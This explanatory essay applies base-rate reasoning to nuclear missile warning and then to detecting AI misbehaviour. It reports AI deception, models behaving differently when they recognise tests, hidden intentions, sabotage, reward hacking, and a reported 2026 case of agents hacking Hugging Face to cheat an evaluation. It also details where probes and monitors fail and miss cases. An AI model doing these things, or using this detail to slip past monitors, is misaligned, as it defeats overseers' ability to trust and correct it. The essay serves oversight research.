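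Combining sensors in one model weakens the protection the second sensor provides. Suppose two independent sensors both give a false alarm in only one case per million. If officers see only the output of a model that combines them, and the model's own errors cause false alarms in another 10 cases per million, the false alarm rate rises to about 11 per million. The remedy is to keep the separate sensor displays and show the model's assessment alongside them.

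### Verdicts that nobody can explain in time

Neural networks often rely on features that people would not recognise as important, so an officer may be unable to tell why a model has reported an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that Petrov could reject the warning on his console because he understood how the satellites worked and knew they could fail. It also warns that opaque systems can present conclusions with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

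But officers can sometimes reject a false warning without knowing its cause. In June 1980 they rejected the false displays before anyone had found the faulty chip, because the direct lines from the sensors showed no missiles. An officer could check a model in the same way if the raw data still arrived by a path that bypassed the model. This would be more reliable than using the model's own explanation. Tamburrini wrote in 2023 that leading AI systems could not do the causal and logical reasoning that explanations often require. Newer models can produce detailed explanations, but even a convincing one may not describe what determined the verdict.

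### Fewer false alarms without missing attacks

A model that examines alarms and rejects those it judges false cannot raise the sensitivity of the whole system and may lower it. Harmless cases are plentiful, so developers can measure how many false alarms the model removes. They cannot measure how many real attacks it would miss, but they can calculate how large a loss of sensitivity would be acceptable.

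Let f be the number of false alarms a year, r the share that the model rejects, and a the number of real attacks a year. Let x be the share of real attacks that the system would have caught without the model but now misses. C is again the cost of responding to a false alarm, and L the loss that a response averts in a real attack. If people respond to every alarm that remains, the model is worth using when

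f × r × C > a × x × L

Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year and one attack every 1,000 years, and the model rejects 90% of false alarms. The largest acceptable value of x is then 900 × C / L.

For a precaution that prevents 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm causes, this limit is 9%. To show with 95% confidence that a model rejects fewer than 9% of real attacks, testers would need to run it on 32 real attacks and see it reject none. No such record exists, so a low false positive rate alone is not enough reason to let the model cancel this kind of alarm.

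The result is different for retaliation. If launching by mistake would do at least as much harm as launching in a real attack would avert, the limit exceeds 100%, so the model would be worth using even if it rejected every real attack. (This leaves out deterrence. An enemy who learned how to make the model reject an attack would have more reason to try one.)

The model's role should therefore differ by stage. Its output could be a reason against taking an irreversible step, but early precautions such as a conference call would go ahead regardless. Having the model label alarms "probably false" instead of cancelling them would do little to preserve the system's sensitivity if officers tend to accept the label.

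Developers can learn about false alarms safely by running a new model on live data without showing its output to the officers on duty.

Machine learning has an easier task in other parts of the nuclear forces. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, names predictive maintenance and operational planning as areas where machine learning could improve efficiency. In maintenance, parts wear out often enough for engineers to check a model's predictions against what happened.

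### Friendly aircraft and Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop, as Messmer recounts. Friendly flights vastly outnumbered hostile missiles in that war, so even a very small error rate could cause such losses.

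In an example with invented numbers, five batteries track each of 30,000 friendly flights and ten hostile missiles. If a battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 50,000 times, the 150,000 friendly tracks produce three mistakes on average. The batteries classify 99.998% of friendly tracks correctly, and if they also detect all ten missiles, 77% of their alarms are real. Few detectors of rare events have such high precision, yet the crews would still fire at three friendly aircraft if they acted on every alarm.

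Each extra battery and flight adds opportunities for false alarms, so a test of one battery would not show the total. Missile warning has the same problem when more sensors feed data to a model that examines every object they detect.

According to Messmer, the main danger of such systems is a wrong decision that operators have too little time or information to challenge. An operator reduces errors only if they can discover that the target is friendly before the missile hits it. But Patriot crews have one advantage over missile warning officers, which is that they face real hostile missiles and so can learn from missed threats as well as false alarms.

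### The Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to their request for comment.

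An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust, and distributed it. One source said the report had "almost started a war". According to Lillis and Cohen, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked more closely and discovered the error.

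This false alarm came from a system that nobody had designed as a detector. Officials told CNN that the US had no single set of standards for verifying information from such tools, so the system's users probably did not know its false positive rate. Even with a low rate, most flagged cargoes could still be harmless, because so few ships carry nuclear components.

The standard format compounded the error by making a chatbot's conclusion look like an analyst's, much as NORAD's line check in 1980 had the same format as an attack warning. The officials caught the mistake because a ship takes a long time to reach port and they could go back to the underlying intelligence. After a missile warning, a President would have minutes to check the intelligence.

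An error like this could also affect missile warning directly. Bruce Blair described a rule that requires warnings from two of three sources: strategic intelligence, satellites and radars. A mistaken AI-assisted report that an enemy was preparing for war would count as one of the two, so a false alarm from either satellites or radars would be enough to meet the rule.

People can easily blame AI too quickly after a military disaster. Agahi also cites the American strike of February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments. But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error.

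### Agreements, reviews and guardrails

Messmer wants all nuclear states to join the commitment that Biden and Xi made, or at least to declare separately that they will keep AI out of launch decisions. This is worth doing, but it would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns or the false report about the ship, because people were in charge in both cases. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For missile warning, one such safeguard might be a rule that officers can always see sensor data that no model has processed.

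A country can adopt rules like that without waiting for an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, promotes "fail-safe reviews": regular, independent examinations of how a country could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. Congress ordered one in its defence legislation for 2022, and its scope included missile warning and attack assessment systems (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2022). The review ended in 2024. The organisation has since held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, according to its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The European Leadership Network (2026) called on every nuclear-armed country to strengthen its safeguards, including those against false warnings, and pointed out that this requires no treaty or verification.

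The lack of verification makes reviews easier to start but harder for other countries to trust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that engineers could adequately test a technology and that it would behave largely as designed. Both assumptions may be wrong for AI. Reviewers are no better able than developers to measure how many real attacks a model would miss, but they can find out whether one model handles the data from every sensor, whether officers can bypass it, and whether anyone has retrained it since its last test.

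A review's scope matters as much as its thoroughness. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* recommends examining both the nuclear system and the conventional weapons platforms, sensors and intelligence around it. The ship incident supports this, because the false report came from a special operations analyst whom a review of missile warning alone would have missed.

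In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) think that better information will not be enough, because leaders can make terrible decisions with accurate facts. They want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses. Their evidence includes a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered whether to continue a winnable ground war with Iran or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike was supported by 31.6% of participants when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to "psychic numbing", the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

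In terms of the threshold rule, the survey suggests that people do not give C its proper weight. A more accurate warning system would not correct this, so guardrails address a problem that reviews of the technology do not. But the survey is only indirect evidence about missile warning, because its participants were ordinary citizens considering a deliberate first strike, with no alarm to interpret and no deadline of a few minutes.

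When survey participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the one that would kill 2 million fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%, because the more destructive option made the other look moderate. Software that showed commanders both options could therefore make a nuclear strike more likely, even if all its figures were correct.

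## Detecting deception and other rare misbehavior in AI systems

An AI agent may deceive its users, cheat on a task or act against its developer's instructions. A detector that detects this behavior early enough lets people stop the agent before it does serious harm. The base-rate arithmetic is the same as in missile warning, but the problem differs in three ways.

A false missile alarm is soon exposed because no missile arrives, but when a detector flags an AI model's answer as deceptive, experts may still disagree after a long investigation. The base rate of AI misbehavior is also less stable than that of nuclear attack, because each new model may misbehave more or less often than the last. Finally, a missile flies the same way in a test launch as in an attack, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently.

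Developers have far more data than a missile warning centre. Agents complete so many harmless tasks that developers can measure very low false positive rates in days instead of centuries, but sensitivity is much harder to measure.

### Reading transcripts and reading activations

A transcript monitor is usually another language model. It receives the task and a record of what the agent wrote and did, and assesses whether the agent misbehaved. The record may include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The monitor can quote the passage that led it to flag the transcript, for a human reviewer to check, but it can only assess what is in the transcript.

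A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The usual kind, a linear probe, works like this:

1. Researchers collect activations from one layer of the model while it processes examples that they have labelled deceptive or honest.
2. They fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones.
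3. For a new answer, the probe computes this sum, often at every token, and combines the results into one score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

Probes take little extra compute because they use activations the model already produces, and they might detect deception that never appears in the text. But a probe gives a score without an explanation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complemented text classifiers well in detecting requests to misuse a model for cyberattacks, though both still had difficulty with data that differed from their training examples.

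### Screening ten million runs a day

Suppose that a developer's agents complete ten million tasks a day and misbehave in one out of every million. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 100,000 false flags a day and at most ten true ones. At five minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take more than 8,000 hours.

The developer can instead pass the flagged runs to a second, more careful check. The table assumes that each check has a sensitivity of 80%, that the second has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that their errors are independent.

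| Stage | Bad runs left | Harmless runs left | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the first check | 8 | About 100,000 | 0.008% |
| After the second check | 6.4 | About 100 | 6% |

People could investigate 106 flags a day. Staging also saves computation, since the expensive check examines only 1% of runs. However, the two checks together miss 3.6 of the ten bad runs. The low number of flags also depends on the second check's false positive rate among the harmless runs that the first one flagged. That rate may be higher than on ordinary runs, because these are likely to be the most suspicious-looking harmless runs and AI models often make the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly flagged 5% of them, 5,000 false flags would remain and only about 0.13% of flags would be real. Developers should therefore measure the second check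 on runs that the first has flagged, not on ordinary runs.

The result also depends on the base rate. If a new model misbehaved in one run in 100,000, about 39% of the remaining flags would be real. At one run in ten million, only 0.6% would be. The number of flags is little help in telling which rate is correct. Ten bad runs raise the average from about 100 flags a day to 106, but chance alone typically moves the daily count by about ten.

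Someone therefore has to investigate the flags, and investigators make mistakes too. If they confirmed every real case but also 5% of the false ones, they would confirm about five false cases a day along with 6.4 real ones, so nearly half of the confirmed cases would be false.

### The argument that reliable labels are lacking

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet label deception well enough to test a detector for it. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had co-written an earlier paper on deception probes. Their subject is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

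1. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest.
2. Whether an example is strategic deception depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.
3. A current model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish, because simpler explanations often fit the same behaviour.
4. Existing test sets do not rule out those explanations.
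5. Researchers therefore can't yet show that a detector works on strategic deception.

The first premise applies mainly to sensitivity. If one run in a million is deceptive, researchers can treat all ordinary runs as honest and still measure the false positive rate accurately. Wrong labels among the positives distort measured sensitivity far more. If 90 of 100 test transcripts labelled "deceptive" are actually role-play, a detector that flags all the role-play but misses all ten real deceptions will appear to have a sensitivity of 90%.

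For the second premise, Smith and his co-authors borrow a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs strategically, because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can investigate by changing the situation. For example, a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, has probably learned a habit rather than a way to fool its owner.

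The third premise rests on how people normally work out what others believe. If they know what an animal wants, such as food or safety, they can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation it can only make more statements. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt.

Smith and colleagues support the fourth premise with several case studies:

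- **Role-play.** A prompt from MASK, a test of AI honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. An actor who says false things on stage is not trying to deceive the audience.
- **Conflicting instructions.** Another test asked a question about viruses, told the model that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which the test would count as deception, and then told the user that it had done so on purpose. It may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the format.
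- **Changed beliefs.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was hard to talk out of it. If the prompt had changed its belief, then "I am Qwen" was not a lie. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

These cases show only that some labels are doubtful. The virus example came from an early version of a dataset that its creators have since revised, and other models may respond differently. Gemini might also have insisted that it was Qwen only because it follows such prompts closely. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because a prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

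They also considered five ways around the problem.

| Workaround | Why it might help | Smith and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent | These are easier to produce than strategic deception | Promising, but researchers still have to establish beliefs and decide whether role-play counts |
| Take labels from the chain of thought | Current models generally write out a plan to deceive | Sound for current models, but it labels any unwritten deception as honest |
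| Train a model to lie or to hold a known belief | Researchers know what they tried to teach it | Useful, but training may create only a reflex, and researchers must still check the belief |
| Study behaviour in realistic agent tasks | A model's actions can contradict its statements | Promising, but such cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them |
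| Hope that detectors trained on simple deception also catch complex deception | Similar hopes have succeeded in machine learning | Possible, but nobody can confirm it without examples of complex deception |

Smith and colleagues conclude that none of these fully solves the problem, but that it is not hopeless. The argument is convincing for detectors of intent but much weaker for detectors of specific actions, since an agent that deletes files without permission has broken a rule whatever it believed. The researchers accept that detecting such actions is useful and probably more tractable. But a detector of harmful actions may raise the alarm only once the harm has begun, whereas a detector of intent could warn earlier.

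### How many deceptive answers probes catch

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes to separate deceptive responses from honest ones. In one test scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on inside information and then lie about it to its boss, so Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play apply to this work too.

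*AgentDecept* (2026) tested similar probes on agents that use tools under pressure. The researchers replayed runs by a Gemini model through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read the second model's activations. Their probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns (single steps of a run), it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A combined probe that covered falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% threshold.

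Halving the false positive rate reduced sensitivity by two-thirds. A stricter threshold normally makes each alarm stronger evidence, but here the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate fell from about 28 to 19, apparently because some harmless turns scored higher than most of the deceptive runs. Raising this probe's threshold further may not make its alarms trustworthy.

The false positive rate is also measured per turn, while the sensitivity is measured per run. If a run has 50 turns, one alarm is enough to flag it, and false alarms on different turns are independent, then a 1% false positive rate per turn would flag about 39% of harmless runs.

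Results also depend on how researchers produce the deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measured how often a probe scored a deceptive response above a paired honest one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.90 to 1.00 when the model was instructed to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when it was not. Tests on instructed deception can therefore greatly overstate how well a probe detects uninstructed deception, which is the kind that matters most.

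One possible reason is that probes learn something other than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict known facts. It notes that some "deception" probes had effectively learned from lies, meaning statements the model had reason to consider false. Such a probe may flag an actor's lines and miss someone who misleads with true statements.

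A probe can also work only if different acts of deception leave a similar trace inside the model. Smith and colleagues illustrate how this condition could fail with a chess program that often plays a particular kind of attack. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program may have no component for that attack, because it chooses each move by a separate search.

Probes can also miss a model that considers its harmful behaviour virtuous, as Haralambiev (2026) describes in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. Many probes look for a conflict between a model's real and stated goals, and such a model has none. Haralambiev proves that no efficient probe can do meaningfully better than chance if the model's beliefs are complex enough. The proof relies on triggers that look random to any efficient program, so it establishes a worst-case limit but doesn't show that ordinary misbehaviour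 is undetectable.

Even a good probe can fail after a routine update to the model it monitors. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises all scores, harmless and deceptive, by half a standard deviation, the AUROC stays the same but the false positive rate rises to 3.4%. In the earlier example, false flags would rise from 100,000 to about 340,000 a day.

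*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern in released updates. A check of whether the probe still ranked cases correctly missed most of the failures. A general check for changes in the data found most of them but also flagged about half of the harmless updates. Estimating the false positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts worked better, and resetting the threshold on such prompts restored the intended rate. This repair needs no examples of misbehaviour, but it can't show whether sensitivity has changed.

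### How well monitors judge transcripts

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases, made up of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and a harmless counterpart for each. The cases covered three kinds of misbehaviour: breaches of safety rules or permissions, answers swayed by a hint or by what the user seems to want, and "specification gaming", in which a model meets the literal terms of a task but not its purpose.

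Yang and colleagues labelled an answer as swayed by a hint only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint and then switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree on the label. These rules make the labels more reliable but exclude ambiguous cases, which a monitor would still encounter in real use.

The share of misbehaviour that the monitors missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. Asking monitors to quote evidence helped them find safety and permission breaches but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little with swayed answers, possibly because the evidence was spread across the text.

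The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. Training on breaches in computer code cut its miss rate on similar cases from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of unfamiliar specification gaming cases, up from 49% before training. Even the 3% false positive rate, which looks good on a balanced test, would produce 300,000 false flags in ten million harmless runs.

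*PreAct-Bench* (2026) asks monitors to predict misbehaviour before it happens. It contains 1,000 step-by-step records from five areas, such as politics and cybersecurity, in ethical and unethical versions. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The score, F1, combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

| Monitor | Average F1 |
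|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| Gemma3-27B, a general language model | 0.839 |
| Probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model | 0.667 |
| Three Qwen3Guard models, built to detect unsafe content | 0.175 to 0.261 |

On a balanced test, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The very small model got exactly this score in all five areas, so it probably flagged every case. The probe's 0.774 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Models generally did worse when they were allowed to reason before answering, and the score of one of the larger ones dropped by 0.208.

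The people's score of 0.907 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. Even that score would be too low for detecting rare events reliably. If people's errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, it would correspond to a sensitivity of about 91% and a false positive rate of about 9%. If one run in 1,000 were heading towards misbehaviour, only about 1% of the runs they flagged would be among them.

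In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) studied what they call hidden intentions, such as a model promoting a product or a political view without saying so. They defined ten categories and gave five prompts in each to three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one example in every category it was tested on. The prompts were likely to bring out the behaviour, so the results don't show how often it occurs in normal use.

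Srivastav and colleagues tested detectors by making two small models show hidden intentions on some topics and not on others. They used 4,000 prompts, and half of the cases contained a hidden intention. They made the intentions obvious and confined each to a single answer, so the test was easier than real auditing. Even so, simple text classifiers failed on new topics, with F1 below 0.15 for several categories, and often flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary with manipulative ones. Language models acting as judges did not solve the problem, even when they were larger or could reason at length. Srivastav and colleagues concluded that auditors of rare manipulation will face either too many false alarms or too many misses unless false positive rates are extremely low.

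Human experts have the same difficulty. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 1% of research projects contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the projects its auditors flagged would contain it.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can create positive examples by training a model to misbehave. The best-known models of this kind are "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic built simple linear probes to detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They trained the probes on small, generic datasets that contained no information specific to the sleeper agents, reasoning that it might be hard for a model to deceive without "thinking" about deception.

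With a sleeper agent, researchers know when the bad behaviour should occur, which solves part of the labelling problem. But Smith and colleagues question whether such a model deceives strategically or has merely learned a reflex. A probe that detects the reflex may not detect a plan that a model forms on its own. Training a sleeper agent might also leave an artificial trace that makes detection easier, as the simulated attacks in DARPA's 1999 test did.

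If real examples do turn up, a few may be enough to train a useful probe, but they can't establish its sensitivity. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) obtained encouraging results with very few positives and plenty of negatives. One of its test tasks was recognising spam, a much simpler concept than deception. The researchers also used a language model to write more positives, but some were very similar to one another.

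### When a model recognises a test

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like ones they would meet in real use. Newer and larger models mostly found them less convincing than prompts from real software. The question might have made the models suspicious, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. This shows that the model could tell the two kinds of prompt apart when asked, but it doesn't show that the model would have considered the matter without being asked.

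A test can be much less informative if the model recognises it as a test. If a model completes 3,000 test runs without misbehaving, the rule of three puts its rate of misbehaviour below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 runs show how it behaves in real use, and the bound rises to one in 100. Forecasts of rare behaviour from small samples have the same weakness, because they depend on the test resembling later use.

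Tests can also overstate how often a model deceives. A model that treats a test as fiction may play a deceiver in it but never deceive a real user. Developers therefore can't correct for models recognizing tests simply by assuming that the true rate of deception is higher than the measured rate.

One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Past incidents make more realistic tests than invented ones, but a detector may do well on them partly because its designers had learned from them.

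### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

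Adding layers reduces false alarms, but each layer can also miss real cases. If each of the four automated layers saw only what the previous one had flagged, and each independently passed on 80% of real cases, people would see 41% of them. At 95% per layer, they would see 81%. The early layers therefore need low thresholds, even though most of what they flag will be harmless. Audits of unflagged traffic can reveal some misses, but only if misses are fairly common. If ten in ten million runs were bad, a random audit of 10,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of including one.

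In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced rules for investigating and disclosing model misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Estimating a base rate would also require the number of runs monitored, the number flagged, the share of flags investigated, and the number of bad runs the monitors missed.

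OpenAI has also used models to search conversations for signs that the user was not well served, even if the user did not notice. Selecting conversations this way should raise the base rate among those that reviewers examine. If it doubled the share of bad cases, it would save a lot of work where misbehaviour is common, but a base rate of one in a million would rise only to two in a million.

Some misbehaviour, such as "reward hacking", is common enough to provide many real examples. A model reward hacks when it earns credit in training or testing without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of reward hacking and probes that detect it. Goodfire sells software for studying AI models, so it has an interest in the result. The paper also recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company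 Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Developers of these detectors have real, serious incidents to learn from, which developers of missile warning systems have never had.

OpenAI's monitor for long-running tasks can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. A pause does little harm, which justifies a low threshold. But suppose a user starts 100 sessions a week, the false positive rate is 1%, and one session in a million is bad. The user would see a false pause about once a week and a real one about once every 190 years, and would probably learn to click "continue" without looking. If the monitor paused only sessions flagged by both checks in the earlier example, false pauses would come about once every 19 years. However, the agent would keep working while the second check ran, so the most dangerous actions may need to wait for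 its result.
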